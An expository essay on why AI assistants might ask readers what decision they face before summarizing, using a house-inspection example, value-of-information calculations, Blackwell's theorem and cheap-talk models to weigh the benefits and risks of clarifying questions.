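# Asking readers what they need to decide before summarizing for them

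## Why a short summary depends on what its reader will decide

Automatic summarization uses software to shorten a text while keeping what is important. Large language models, the systems behind chat assistants, can shorten almost any document on request. But what is important depends on why the reader opened the document, and people who ask for a summary seldom say why. One proposed remedy is for the assistant to first ask what the reader has to decide.

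Suppose an inspector's long report on a house describes a failing foundation and a sound heating system, among many smaller findings, and someone asks an assistant to cut it to one sentence. A buyer needs to know about the foundation, while a tenant staying for one winter needs to know about the heating. If the assistant writes "The heating is sound", the summary is true and tells the tenant what they need to know. But the buyer assumes that even a one-sentence summary would mention anything serious, buys the house, and loses a lot of money on it.

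Here, a *misleading summary* is one whose statements are all true but which leads its reader to a worse decision than the full source would. "The heating is sound" misleads the buyer but not the tenant, so nobody can find the fault by studying the sentence alone. Checking it for errors against the inspector's report does not help either. A checker can look up an invented claim, but an omitted fact leaves no words to verify, as *COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026), a paper on detecting omissions, points out. A writer can also mislead without intending any harm. *JANUS* (2026), a paper on slanted but factual writing by language models, draws on older research into "paltering", the strategic use of true statements to create a false impression. A seller's agent who wrote "The heating is sound" would be paltering, whereas the assistant only had room for one sentence and chose the wrong finding for this reader.

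A *decision flip* occurs when a reader makes a different decision from the summary than from the full source. Flips are easier to count than misleading summaries, because counting misleading summaries requires judging which decision was worse. *When Summaries Distort Decisions* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2026) uses the term for financial documents, where the decision is whether to take a bearish, neutral or bullish view of a company. Some flips do no harm. If the inspector had misjudged the foundation, a buyer whose summary omitted the foundation might decide better than one who read the full report.

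Sparck Jones (1998), in *Automatic summarising*, proposed judging a summary by the decision that follows from it. She imagined a service that sends public librarians short summaries of book reviews, and argued that the proper test is whether the librarians buy the same books as they would have bought after reading the reviews. She called the general-purpose summary an *ignis fatuus*, something pursued but never reached, and held that a summary's content should follow from its purpose factors, which are its audience, use and situation. She called a situation "tied" if the summarizer knows in advance who will read the summary, for what and when, and "floating" otherwise. The librarians are a floating case, since the service does not know its individual readers or what else they will take into account. Sparck Jones ranked the purpose factors above all others, but ter Hoeve, Kiseleva and de Rijke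 (2020), in *What Makes a Good and Useful Summary?*, found that researchers still gave them little attention.

### What the assistant does not know

The buyer and the tenant have different *decision problems*. A decision problem consists of the reader's options, what each option would lead to in each possible state of the world, and what the reader already believes. van Rooy (2003), in *Questioning to resolve decision problems*, writes this as a triple ⟨P, U, A⟩. A is the set of available actions, here buying or walking away. U assigns a number to each action in each possible state, so buying a house on a failing foundation gets a very low number and buying a solid one gets a high number. P is the probability the buyer gives each state before reading anything. The tenant has a different A and U. A failing foundation barely affects the value of a one-winter lease, but a dead boiler greatly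 reduces it.

The *unknown-reader problem* is the difficulty of choosing what to keep in a short summary without knowing what decision the reader faces. More space helps only up to a point. In two sentences, the assistant could mention both the foundation and the heating, but it would have no room for the wiring, which an insurer needs to know about, or the shared wall, which a neighbor needs to know about.

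The most informative finding may not help the reader decide. *Information gain* is how much an answer reduces uncertainty, whether or not that changes what anyone does. *Extending rational models of communication from beliefs to actions* (Sumers, Hawkins and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a friend about to step into a busy street. Without some notion of relevance, mentioning a passing cloud would be as informative as mentioning an oncoming car. The car matters because the friend is deciding whether to cross. Decision theory has a separate measure for this, the *value of information*, which is how much having an answer before acting improves the outcome on average.

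A summarizer does not need to ask readers what they will decide when they all face the same known decision. Hsu and Tan (2021), in *Decision-Focused Summarization*, mention doctors who need a summary of medical notes to judge a patient's risk of pancreatic cancer, where a knee injury is irrelevant. Their method learns what is relevant from past texts paired with known outcomes, so someone has to specify the decision before training. A general chat assistant cannot rely on knowing the reader's decision in advance.

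Cachola, Kriz and colleagues (2026), in *Information Satisfaction*, focus on the reader's role instead. A biomedical researcher and a family doctor need different summaries of the same vaccine paper, and a short request is unlikely to reveal which of them is asking. Role and expertise change less than requests do, so a system could record them once rather than ask every time. But that record would not distinguish a doctor deciding what to tell a worried patient from the same doctor deciding whether to order the vaccine for the practice.

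### The remedy and where it may fail

A *clarifying question* is one the assistant asks the user before answering, to learn what the request left out. *Elicitation* is getting people to state their goals or preferences by asking them, rather than inferring these from other evidence such as a job title or past conversations. In the house case, the assistant would be able to distinguish the buyer from the tenant by asking "What are you deciding?", though this would add one more exchange.

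A reader asked what they need to decide may answer wrongly. For example, someone may sincerely say that a house will be a family home but later rent it to students, for whom the inspector's remarks on the fire exits would have mattered most. A reader may also not know the answer. Someone who has only begun to wonder about moving has no decision to report, and needs *intent discovery*, meaning help forming a goal, more than a question that assumes they already have one.

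The decision can also change after the summary is written. Suppose the tenant truthfully says what they need to decide and gets the sentence about the heating, and in spring the landlord offers to sell. The tenant rereads the summary, which was written for the earlier decision, finds nothing alarming in it, and buys. Sparck Jones thought some uncertainty of this kind was unavoidable, because people make summaries for future use.

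### Three kinds of clarifying question

Some clarifying questions are about what a word or name refers to. If the user has inspection reports on two houses in Mill Road and wants a summary of "the Mill Road report", the assistant has to ask which one. Su and Cardie (2026), in *Knowing but Not Showing*, sort ambiguous requests by cause, including unstated times, places and versions. For example, "Who played Annie?" has several answers because there are several films of *Annie*. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) formally defines what a clarification must achieve. A clarification of "Who voiced the snake in The Jungle Book?" must leave exactly one correct answer, for instance by naming the 1967 animated film, and must still be about the snake.

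Other questions ask which of several acceptable options the user prefers, such as plain words or technical ones. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) treats "soft attributes", descriptions whose meaning depends on the preferences of the person using them, separately from factual queries. *Conversational Information Seeking* (2022), a survey of search by dialogue, also lists disambiguation and preference as different classes. In practice, the two overlap. In *Ask Precisely, Assume Wisely* (2026), a user's preferences determine what an ambiguous term means, such as whether "seniority" refers to age or rank.

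A question about purpose asks what the user will do with the answer. Its effect is clearest when no word is ambiguous and taste is not involved. Van Rooy repeats an example from earlier linguists in which Jill, in Helsinki, is asked whether she knows where she is and answers "Helsinki". This satisfies the flight attendant if she is about to step off a plane, but if she is about to step out of a taxi, where she needs a more exact location, the driver concludes that she does not really know.

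Most research on clarifying questions from language models concerns what the user means or prefers. Zhang, Bao and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely*, observe that earlier work mostly targets requests with several valid readings. They add requests that lack details, such as "recommend a laptop" with no budget or use case. *LHAW* (2026) divides the reasons for clarification into semantic ambiguity and missing information without which the task fails. One of the five categories in *ClarifyMT-Bench* (Luo, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is unclear intent, as in "Help me write a report." Asking about the laptop's use case comes close to asking about purpose. But the "goal" in these schemes is mostly the job the assistant should do, rather than what a reader will decide after reading the finished text.

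The request "Summarize this inspection report in one sentence" leaves out what the reader needs to decide about the house. It names one document, one task and one length, so a system that looks for ambiguous words will find none. It is still an *underspecified request*, one that leaves out information on which the best answer depends. *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?* (2026) explains that such gaps are hard to notice because the wording of an underspecified request gives no sign of what is missing, whereas the wording of an ambiguous request contains its competing readings. Users also rarely know what the model lacks. The paper discusses missing facts about a case, like those a doctor needs about a patient, but a missing purpose is just as hard to notice.

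### Why "I am deciding whether to buy" is only part of the answer

Suppose the assistant asks, and the reader replies, "I am deciding whether to buy." The reply rules out the tenant's summary but leaves much of the decision problem unspecified. According to Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024), in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions*, a complete decision problem specifies the possible states of the world, the available actions, a rule that scores each action in each state, and the prior probabilities of the states. Their example is a person deciding whether to book a flight that may be late. If the experimenters do not explain how they will score the choices, participants will make different guesses about what to aim for. An assistant that knows only that the reader is deciding whether to buy must likewise guess what the reader is aiming for.

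A buyer may have options besides buying or walking away. One who can still bargain needs to know what repairs the foundation requires, and one who could hire a structural engineer needs to know what the inspector couldn't examine.

Readers also differ in what they have at stake. A developer who plans to tear the house down cares much more about asbestos than about the foundation. A family putting in all its savings cannot accept a risk that a landlord who owns many houses could. *Honesty and Its Limits* (2026), a philosophical paper on AI and honest speech, makes attention to the listener's stakes a condition of honesty. In its example, Norma has formed a careful belief that it will not rain, and may reasonably act on it herself. But Bob has a high-stakes decision to make, so before telling him, Norma should consider whether she would rely on that belief in his place.

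What a short summary should include also depends on what the reader already believes. A buyer who has already heard about the foundation from the seller learns nothing from "The foundation is failing", but might change plans after reading "The crack is still widening".

The closer the assistant comes to giving a verdict, the more it needs to know about the reader's situation. Sumers and colleagues distinguish a speaker who picks an action and steers the listener toward it ("Cross after that car passes!") from one who helps the listener choose well ("Look both ways!"). An assistant that writes "Do not buy this house" has to be right about the price, the buyer's savings and the alternatives, but if it writes "The foundation is failing", it can leave those to the buyer, who knows them.

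### Asking for the decision or for the facts

An assistant could ask which facts the reader wants instead of asking about the decision. In query-focused summarization, an established branch of the field, the user supplies a question along with the document, and the system writes a summary that answers it without needing the user's reason for asking. In *Does This Summary Answer My Question?*, Spinoso-Di Piano and Cheung (2024) choose among candidate summaries partly by how well a model of the reader could recover the answer from each. One question in their data, about a meeting transcript, is what a certain participant thought about computational resources.

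Van Rooy argues that people want particular facts because those facts help them resolve a decision problem. A reader who asks for particular facts has therefore already judged which ones bear on the decision, without having read the document. For example, a buyer whose last house had a leaking roof asks an assistant about the roof in an inspection report. The assistant correctly answers that the roof is fine and never mentions the foundation. If the assistant had asked about the decision, the buyer would have said "whether to buy", and the assistant, which has the whole report, would have had to work out that the foundation mattered too.

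Telling the assistant about a decision works better than asking for specific facts only if the assistant is the better judge of which facts bear on that decision. A structural engineer buying a house may know which measurements matter and do well to ask for them directly. Some readers will also prefer to keep a divorce or a planned bid private, and asking for a fact reveals less than stating a purpose. But someone who asks for a summary usually doesn't know what the document contains, so they can't easily list the facts that matter in it.

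Much of the evidence on clarifying questions comes from tests with a *simulated user*, a language model that plays the user in training or testing and has a goal hidden from the assistant. In Zhang and colleagues' version, the simulated user has the complete request and reveals a missing piece only when the assistant asks a question that matches it. Such tests can measure whether a model asks useful questions, but they can't show that people have a goal ready to state, because the designers supplied one. Evidence on that comes from experiments with human participants, studies of how accurately people report what they want, and observation of reference librarians and of assistants in everyday use. To judge whether an answer given today will still help a reader months later, we need decision theory and tests that reuse a summary for a decision its writer didn't know about.

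## What decision theory says a question is worth

An assistant that has room for one finding from the inspector's report, and doesn't ask who is reading, could always report the foundation or always report the heating. Both policies produce true sentences of about the same length. Around 1950, statisticians worked out exactly when one source of information is better than another for everybody. Their condition also applies to summaries, and under it neither policy is better until someone specifies the reader.

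### When one source is better for everyone

In this theory, an experiment is anything that produces a signal whose probabilities depend on the state of the world, such as a blood test, a house inspection or a summary. With finitely many states and signals, an experiment is a table μ whose entry in row s and column x is the probability of signal x when the true state is s. Another experiment ν is a *garbling* of μ if ν = μQ, where Q is a table of the probabilities of turning each signal of μ into each signal of ν, whatever the state. A garbling is a degraded copy, because anyone who has μ's signal could produce ν's by discarding information.

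QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* includes a numerical example that would fit an inspector who grades foundations as good, unclear or bad. A sound foundation gets "good" 60% of the time, "unclear" 30% and "bad" 10%, and a failing one gets the reverse. An assistant then tosses a coin to replace each "unclear" with "good" or "bad", so 75% of sound foundations and 25% of failing ones come out as "good". If half of all foundations are sound, a "good" from the inspector means an 86% chance that the foundation is sound, but a "good" from the assistant means only a 75% chance. A buyer who requires at least an 80% chance would buy after the inspector's "good" but never after the assistant's. Nobody can recover the inspector's grades from the assistant's, because the assistant's do not show which ones came from a coin toss.

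Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, showed that if ν is a garbling of μ, every decision-maker can do at least as well with μ as with ν, because anyone with μ's signal can run it through Q and then act as they would have acted on ν. The converse, which is harder to prove, is that if every decision-maker does at least as well with μ, whatever their options and stakes, then ν must be a garbling of μ. In 1951 Blackwell proved this only for two possible states and left the general case open. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, credited Sherman and Stein with extending the result to all experiments with finitely many outcomes, gave a new proof, and removed the restriction to finitely many outcomes. The two directions together make up Blackwell's theorem. It follows that if ν is not a garbling of μ, at least one decision-maker would do better with ν.

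Neither of the two one-fact summaries is a garbling of the other. The foundation summary is "The foundation is sound" both for a house where everything is sound and for a house where only the heating is bad. Anything generated from that sentence, even with coin tosses, therefore has the same probabilities for both houses. The heating summary differs between them, so no table Q can turn the foundation summary into the heating summary. The same argument rules out the reverse. By Blackwell's theorem, each summary is better than the other for some decision-maker, and the buyer and the tenant are examples.

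An assistant can make other comparisons without knowing anything about the reader. Each one-fact summary is a garbling of a summary that reports both facts, and any summary that adds nothing from elsewhere is a garbling of the full report. A reader who interprets the words correctly and has unlimited time therefore never expects to be worse off with an extra fact. But an assistant at its length limit must remove one fact to add another, and the theorem does not rank summaries that differ in this way, so the assistant needs to know something about the reader to choose between them.

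### The value-of-information formula

Asking is one way to find out, but it takes the reader's time. Decision theory puts a number on what the answer is worth, for comparison with that cost:

V(q) = Σ P(z) · max E[u(a, θ) | z] − max E[u(a, θ)]

Here q is the question and z is one of its possible answers. P(z) is the probability of that answer before anyone asks, and Σ sums over all the answers. The unknown state is θ, and u(a, θ) is how good action a is in that state. E[… | z] averages over the states using beliefs updated by the answer, while the plain E uses present beliefs. Each "max" picks the action a with the highest average. The first term is therefore the average result of choosing after hearing the answer, and the second is the average result of the best choice without it.

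Raiffa and Schlaifer (1961), in *Applied Statistical Decision Theory*, call this difference the expected value of sample information. If the answer would reveal θ completely, it is the expected value of perfect information, the most any question about θ could be worth. Subtracting the expected cost of getting the answer gives the net gain. An answer that leaves the choice unchanged has a value of zero. V(q) is never negative for someone who updates beliefs correctly, since they could always ignore the answer. *Adding Decision Problem Makes Information More Valuable* (2026) derives this from the fact that the best achievable average is a convex function of a person's beliefs.

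When an assistant asks the question, θ is what the user needs, a is the text the assistant could write, and u is how well that text serves the user. *Learning to Clarify Underspecified Intents Under Limited Interaction* (M R, Cherep and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula in this form. In its example, a user requests a picture of a family at breakfast, and the assistant could ask about the food or about the wood of the table. Either answer would settle something the request left open, but the question about the table is probably worth more if the picture is for a furniture catalog.

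### The house example in numbers

Suppose the foundation and the heating are each bad with probability 0.3, independently. With probability 0.6 the reader is a buyer who cares only about the foundation, and with probability 0.4 a tenant who cares only about the heating. Accepting the house is worth +10 if the relevant part is good and −30 if it is bad, and declining is worth 0. The summary has room for one fact. Readers believe the fact and infer nothing from the assistant's choice to report that one.

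Without a summary, accepting brings 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 30 = −2 on average, so both readers decline and get 0. A reader who learns the relevant fact accepts when it is good and declines when it is bad, which brings 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7 on average. A reader who learns only the other fact has no new reason to accept, so they still decline and get 0.

| What the assistant does | Buyer (0.6) | Tenant (0.4) | Average |
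|---|---|---|---|
| Writes no summary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always reports the foundation | 7 | 0 | 4.2 |
| Always reports the heating | 0 | 7 | 2.8 |
| Asks, then reports the relevant fact | 7 | 7 | 7 |

Without asking, the assistant does best by reporting the foundation every time, for an average of 4.2. Asking first raises the average to 7, so the question is worth 2.8 before subtracting the burden of asking it.

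All of that 2.8 comes from readers who are renting. The answer "I'm buying" is worth nothing because the assistant writes the same sentence it would have written without asking. If the reader answers "I'm renting", the assistant changes the sentence and the reader gains 7. This happens 40% of the time, and 0.4 × 7 = 2.8. *Act or Clarify?* (2026), a paper on when people ask clarifying questions, describes the same quantity as expected regret, which is how much the best available guess loses on average compared with acting on full information.

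*Value of Information* (2026) proposes a rule for assistants based on this calculation. At each turn, the assistant estimates the value of each candidate question, subtracts a fixed penalty for asking, and asks the best one only if the result is positive. If the penalty for making a reader answer is 1, the question about the house has a net value of 1.8. The value to buyers falls from 7 to 6 and the value to tenants rises from 0 to 6, so asking helps only tenants and leaves buyers worse off.

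With these stakes, the value of the question is 7 times the share of the smaller group. It peaks at 3.5 when buyers and tenants are equally common, and falls to 0.35 when only one reader in twenty is a tenant. The calculation treats a point for a tenant as equal to a point for a buyer. If one winter's lease mattered a tenth as much as a purchase, the question would be worth 0.28, and an assistant that maximizes the average would skip it if asking took away 1 point.

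The question's value of 2.8 also depends on how readers interpret what the summary omits. In the previous section, the buyer assumed the foundation was fine when the summary didn't mention it. If tenants assume the same about the heating, they accept every house whose summary mentions only the foundation and lose 2 on average. Always reporting the foundation then yields 0.6 × 7 − 0.4 × 2 = 3.4, and the question is worth 3.6. These tenants would be better off with no summary. This does not contradict the rule that information never has negative value, because that rule applies only to readers who draw correct conclusions.

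Readers who know how the assistant chooses its one fact can instead infer something about the fact it leaves out. Suppose the assistant reports a bad foundation whenever there is one, reports bad heating if only the heating is bad, and otherwise writes "The foundation is sound." A tenant who knows this rule and reads that the foundation is sound can infer that the heating works too. Buyers still get 7, and tenants now get 4.9, because they accept whenever both parts are sound, which happens with probability 0.49. The average is 6.16, so asking adds only 0.84. Relying on inference is therefore a serious alternative to asking when a report covers two things. But a real inspection lists dozens of findings and nearly always has some bad news, so a reader who reads about one defect can infer little about the rest.

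### Why information gain gives different answers

Many systems instead choose clarifying questions by information gain. The usual measure of uncertainty is Shannon entropy, H = −Σ P(θ) log₂ P(θ), which is 1 bit for a fair coin toss and 0 when the state is certain. The information gain of a question is the entropy before the answer minus the average entropy after it.

In the house example, asking "Are you buying or renting?" removes 0.97 bits of uncertainty about the reader. Suppose readers are equally likely to live in any of eight towns, and that the town is unrelated to whether they buy or rent. Asking "Which town do you live in?" would then remove 3 bits. But the assistant would report the foundation whichever town the reader named, so the question is worth nothing. An assistant that literally followed a rule to ask whatever removes the most uncertainty about the reader would ask about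 the town.

A system can avoid this mistake by measuring uncertainty about its own output. *CLAIM* (2026), a method for choosing clarifying questions, has several language models answer the user's request, groups the answers by meaning, and calculates the entropy of the groups. For each candidate question, it adds a simulated reply from the user, repeats the procedure, and keeps the question that lowers the entropy most. Asking about the town should lower the entropy very little, because the reply would not change the summary.

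But this measure still doesn't account for the stakes. If the loss from accepting a bad house in the example falls from 30 to 10, uninformed readers now accept and get 4 on average. Learning the relevant fact is then worth 3 to them instead of 7, and the question is worth 0.4 × 3 = 1.2. With a loss of 1, the question is worth 0.12. In all three versions, it removes the same 0.97 bits and leads to the same two summaries. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), which applies the value-of-information formula in a language model, likewise objects that information gain does not measure how much an answer improves the result.

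Howard (1966, reprinted 1983) argued in *Information Value Theory* that probabilities alone cannot measure the importance of information. If losing everything in the stock market and having whale steak for supper are equally probable, Shannon's theory assigns the same information to both. Howard's main example is a company bidding for a contract. Its own costs are equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and the lowest rival bid anywhere between 0 and 2. The company's best bid is 5/4, with an expected profit of 27/96. Knowing its costs before bidding would add 1/96 to that profit, while knowing the rival bid would add 27/96. The rival bid's range is twice as wide, so at any fixed precision, learning the bid removes only one more bit of uncertainty than learning the costs. It is worth 27 times as much because the company can then decide whether to win the contract.

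Knowing both numbers adds 29/96, more than their two separate values combined. Likewise, one answer from a reader may become useful only after another. An assistant that scores questions one at a time, as in *Value of Information*, can therefore stop asking too early.

Information gain and the value of information agree in the special case where a person's only task is to state probabilities and their score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to the truth. Entropy is only one of many measures of uncertainty. As QuantEcon explains, one source is at least as good as another for every decision-maker exactly when it reduces expected uncertainty at least as much under every concave measure. The two one-fact summaries tie on entropy, since each removes 0.88 bits of uncertainty about the house, but one is worth 7 to the buyer and the other is worth 0.

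### How many questions, and who loses when there are none

A reader who says "I am deciding whether to buy" has not specified everything. An assistant could ask more questions or guess the rest from the answers it has. *When to Ask a Question* (Park, Donahue and Raghavan, 2026) analyzes this choice mathematically. Its model concerns users' preferences about generated content, such as a travel itinerary, but it also fits a report with n findings, each of which a reader either wants or does not.

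In the model, each user has n yes-or-no preferences and belongs to one of two clusters. A user is in cluster 0 with probability α and starts with n zeros. Otherwise the user is in cluster 1 and starts with n ones. Each preference then flips with probability p, which is below one half. The assistant knows α and p but not the user's cluster. It asks about k of the preferences, gets truthful answers, and fills in the remaining n − k by guessing. If B of those guesses are wrong, the user's utility is

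U = n − k − B

A question therefore carries the same penalty as a wrong guess. Asking about one preference prevents at most one wrong guess, and the assistant would often have guessed right anyway, so the question is worth asking only if the answer also improves its guesses about other preferences.

With ten preferences and two equally common clusters, an assistant that asks nothing gets half of the preferences wrong on average, and U averages 5. If nobody deviates from their cluster (p = 0), one answer reveals all ten preferences and U rises to 9. With p = 0.1, an answer predicts each of the other nine preferences correctly 82% of the time, and U averages 7.38. With p = 0.4, it predicts them correctly only 52% of the time, U averages 4.68, and the assistant does better not to ask. Park and colleagues find that for every n above 2, one question is best at some levels of p and none at others.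 For summaries, p reflects how well a reader's purpose predicts which findings they need. A developer who plans to tear the house down, for example, needs different findings from most buyers.

Larger requests justify more questions, because each answer informs more guesses. With 30 preferences, asking two or more questions can be best when p and α are both intermediate, which means the assistant has some idea of the cluster but is not sure.

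The results change when one cluster is much larger. With 90% of users in one cluster and three or six preferences, asking nothing gives the highest average utility at every level of p. With six preferences and p = 0, an assistant that guesses from the majority gives nine users in ten a utility of 6. It gets none of the tenth user's preferences right, so that user's utility is 0 and the average is 5.4. Asking one question would give everyone 5, which lowers the average by 0.4, so an assistant that maximizes the average does not ask. Park and colleagues conclude that maximizing average utility systematically underserves users with unusual preferences, even when a single question would identify them. In the house example, tenants would be underserved in this way if they were rare enough.

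Park and colleagues also replace average utility with a measure that gives more weight to users with low utility. A parameter γ sets how much more: at γ = 0 the measure is the ordinary average, and as γ grows it comes closer to counting only the worst-off. With some aversion to inequality, the assistant may hedge by filling in some preferences to suit each cluster, much as a longer summary for an unknown reader might cover mainly the foundation but include a line about the heating. When p is small, it also asks more questions at first as γ rises. At very high γ it stops asking altogether, because the model always includes some improbable user who deviates on every preference the assistant guesses, and questions burden everyone without helping that user.

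That last result depends on how much each question reduces utility, as an exercise with real preferences shows. Park and colleagues took a dataset in which 5,000 people ranked ten kinds of sushi, and counted each person's top two as liked and the other eight as not liked. A decision tree ordered the questions by information gain. For each k, the program took a person's first k answers from the data and filled in the rest with the most probable values. Each question subtracted 0.3 from utility instead of 1. Average utility was highest with four questions, and asking one or two was no better than asking none. With γ = 5 the best number was nine, and with γ = 10 it was all ten. Asking all ten leaves every user with 10 − 3 = 7, so a strong concern for the worst-off favors more questions here rather than none.

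The exercise shows that the best number of questions can depend on how much the designer cares about inequality, for real tastes as well as invented clusters. Nobody had to answer any questions, so the exercise does not measure how people react to ten in a row. Park and colleagues note that their model assigns the same burden to every question for every user, while the real burden varies with the person and the question.

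Park and colleagues' assistant may ask only about single preferences, not about the cluster a user belongs to. They justify this by noting that clusters may have no clear names, and that users may not want to reveal something like their financial status. Under this rule, learning that a reader wants to hear about the boiler only suggests that the reader is a tenant. A summarizer can often do better by asking one question about purpose, because "buying" and "renting" are ordinary words and the answer identifies the cluster directly.

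### What the calculations take for granted

In the house example and in the model of Park and colleagues, every answer is true. Howard observed that the value-of-information formula can also handle a clairvoyant who is incompetent or dishonest, but someone then has to estimate how often the answers are wrong. The next section shows how wrong answers change the value of asking.

The calculations also assume that the reader has a goal, knows it, and keeps it until the decision. Raiffa and Schlaifer take the decision-maker's preferences and probabilities as given, which is reasonable for a manager deciding whether to test a batch of parts. The calculations therefore do not cover someone who has only begun to think about moving, or a tenant whose goal changes when offered the chance to buy.

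Finally, the assistant must know which readers are possible, how common they are, and which fact each one needs. If only 30% of readers are buyers but the assistant believes 60% are, it will still report the foundation by default, for an average benefit of 2.1 instead of 4.2. The question is now worth 4.9, but the assistant still estimates 2.8, so if asking reduces the benefit by 3, it wrongly decides not to ask. The calculation also omits any reader the assistant hasn't considered, such as an insurer who needs to know about the wiring. If the assistant offers only "buying" and "renting" as answers, the insurer cannot correct it, but an open question such as "What are you deciding?" would let the insurer describe their decision.

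## What theory says when the answer is wrong, missing or out of date

In the house example, asking readers whether they are buying or renting raises the average benefit from 4.2 to 7 if every reader names the right decision. But some will name the wrong one. For instance, someone signing a lease with an option to buy may say "renting", although the decision with the most at stake is whether to use the option.

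### When readers name the wrong decision

Let e be the probability that a reader names the wrong decision, assumed equal for buyers and tenants. A reader who names the right decision receives the relevant fact, which is worth 7, while one who names the wrong decision receives the other fact, declines the house and gets 0. Readers therefore average 7(1 − e) if the assistant follows their answers, and 4.2 if it asks nothing and always reports the foundation. Following the answers is better when 7(1 − e) > 4.2, which means e must be below 0.4.

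That limit, 0.4, equals the tenants' share of readers because the default sentence is wrong only for tenants. The default is right for 60% of readers and the answers are right for a share 1 − e, so asking helps only if readers are right about themselves more often than the assistant's best guess is. If only one reader in twenty were a tenant, the guess would be right 95% of the time, and answers with an error rate of 6% would be worse than the guess. The burden of answering also lowers the limit. If it takes away 1 point when 40% of readers are tenants, the comparison becomes 6 − 7e > 4.2, and e must be below about 0.26.

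An assistant that knows the error rate does not have to believe every answer. Among 100 readers with e = 0.3, 28 tenants correctly say "renting" and 18 buyers say it by mistake, so someone who says it is still more likely to be a tenant. With e = 0.4, there are 24 of each. Above 0.4, most of the people who say "renting" are buyers, so the assistant does best to report the foundation to everyone. Asking then doesn't help, but its only harm is the burden of answering. An assistant that treats the stated purpose as an instruction can do worse than one that never asked. At e = 0.5, its readers average 3.5.

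It also matters who makes the mistakes. A tenant who says "buying" gets the foundation sentence, which the assistant would have written anyway, so asking never does worse than the default if only tenants err. If only buyers err, at rate e, the average is 7 − 4.2e, and following the answers beats the default until two buyers in three get it wrong.

The calculation so far assumes that a reader who gets the wrong fact stays cautious. But someone who has just told an assistant what they are deciding may expect it to mention any problem that bears on that decision, and may take silence to mean there is none. A buyer who said "renting" then reads only that the heating is sound, assumes the foundation is too, and buys. Accepting a house without the relevant fact still brings −2 on average, so the average for all readers becomes 7(1 − e) − 2e = 7 − 9e. This exceeds 4.2 only if e is below about 0.31,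 compared with the earlier limit of 0.4.

This limit, unlike the first, depends on the stakes. If a bad house cost 60 instead of 30, a buyer who trusted the silence would lose 11 on average, and e would have to stay below about 0.16. The limit also assumes that being asked a question is what makes readers trust silence. If they trust it just as much without being asked anything, the default sentence yields only 3.4, as the previous section calculated, and the limit goes back to 0.4. Experiments with people are needed to measure e and to find out whether a question makes people less careful.

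A missing answer does less damage than a wrong one. Suppose a share m of readers reply "I don't know yet" and later buy or rent in the usual proportions. The assistant gives them the foundation sentence, which is worth 4.2 on average, so the overall average is 7 − 2.8m, which never drops below the default. Offering "not sure yet" as a reply therefore helps whenever it attracts readers who would otherwise have picked at random.

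### Readers with a reason to shade their answer

Some wrong answers are deliberate. For example, a buyer using the chat assistant on an estate agent's website may not want to reveal a planned bid. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, a paper in economic theory, sorts most models of such situations into two groups. In the first, people can withhold information but cannot lie, because others can verify what they say. In the second, they can say anything. The second group fits here because an assistant usually cannot check why someone wants a summary.

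*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) is the founding work in this area. In its model, a sender who knows something the receiver does not sends a message, and the receiver then takes an action that affects both. In the house case, the reader is the sender, the answer is the message, and the assistant's summary is the action.

Economists usually illustrate the model with a scale from 0 to 1. A reader's position on the scale is the amount of risk they can bear, and all positions are equally likely. The assistant wants its summary, which can range from strict to lenient, to match that position. The reader loves the house and wants the summary to be more lenient by an amount b. Each side's loss is the squared distance between the summary and what that side wants.

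If b = 0.05 and the assistant believed exact numbers, a reader at 0.40 would claim 0.45 and get the summary they wanted. An assistant that expected this would subtract 0.05, readers would add more in response, and exact numbers would become unreliable. Readers can still answer reliably in broad categories. Suppose "low" means a position below 0.13, "medium" means 0.13 to 0.47, and "high" means anything above. The assistant responds with the middle of the chosen range, which is 0.07, 0.30 or 0.73. The reader at 0.40 still wants 0.45, which is closer to 0.30 than to 0.73, so they do best by truthfully answering "medium".

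With b = 0.05, the answers can distinguish at most three categories. With b = 0.1 they can distinguish only two, and from b = 0.25 upward they carry no information. Crawford and Sobel proved that in every equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its behavior alone, the sender reports only a range. They also showed, under further assumptions, that the receiver does better when the two sides' preferences are closer. In *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*, Kono and Kandori (2021) identified incorrect statements in the original proof that such equilibria exist and supplied a corrected proof, which left the theorem unchanged.

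This is a reason for a summarizer to prefer coarse questions. Someone who would distort their answer to "How much could you afford to lose?" may still answer "Are you buying or renting?" truthfully. When the reader and the assistant share the single goal of a good decision for the reader, b = 0 and the reader has nothing to gain by distorting the answer.

Crawford and Sobel's model fits best when the reader wants a particular verdict. For example, a buyer who needs a reassuring page to show a reluctant spouse wants a different summary from the one a careful assistant would write. Someone going through a divorce, or looking for a cheap house after losing a job, may want the same summary as the assistant but find it embarrassing or intrusive to explain why. The model leaves out that discomfort because it assumes that a message affects the sender only through the receiver's response. Such a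 reader is better off declining to answer than inventing an answer, for the same reason that saying "I don't know yet" does less harm than giving a mistaken answer.

When a sender deliberately shades the truth, adding honest errors can improve communication. *Noisy talk* (Blume, Board and Kawamura, 2007) changes the model so that, with some probability, a random message replaces the one sent. In the standard example, a small enough amount of this noise can make communication better for almost every size of disagreement. The paper cites an example by the game theorist Roger Myerson in which a carrier pigeon arrives only half the time. The sender releases it in only one of two situations. If it arrives, the receiver knows the situation, and if it does not, the receiver cannot tell whether it was lost or never sent. That doubt makes communication possible in a case where a reliable messenger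 would have failed. The benefit requires both sides to know the error rate and adjust to it, which someone typing a reply to a chatbot is unlikely to do.

### Possibilities the reader has never thought of

A reader can be honest, certain and correct about every option they have in mind and still leave out the one that will matter. For example, a first-time buyer may never have thought of letting the house out. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) sets out a theory of how beliefs change when people become aware of something new. Its central feature is that a person's picture of what might happen contains only acts and consequences they have already thought of.

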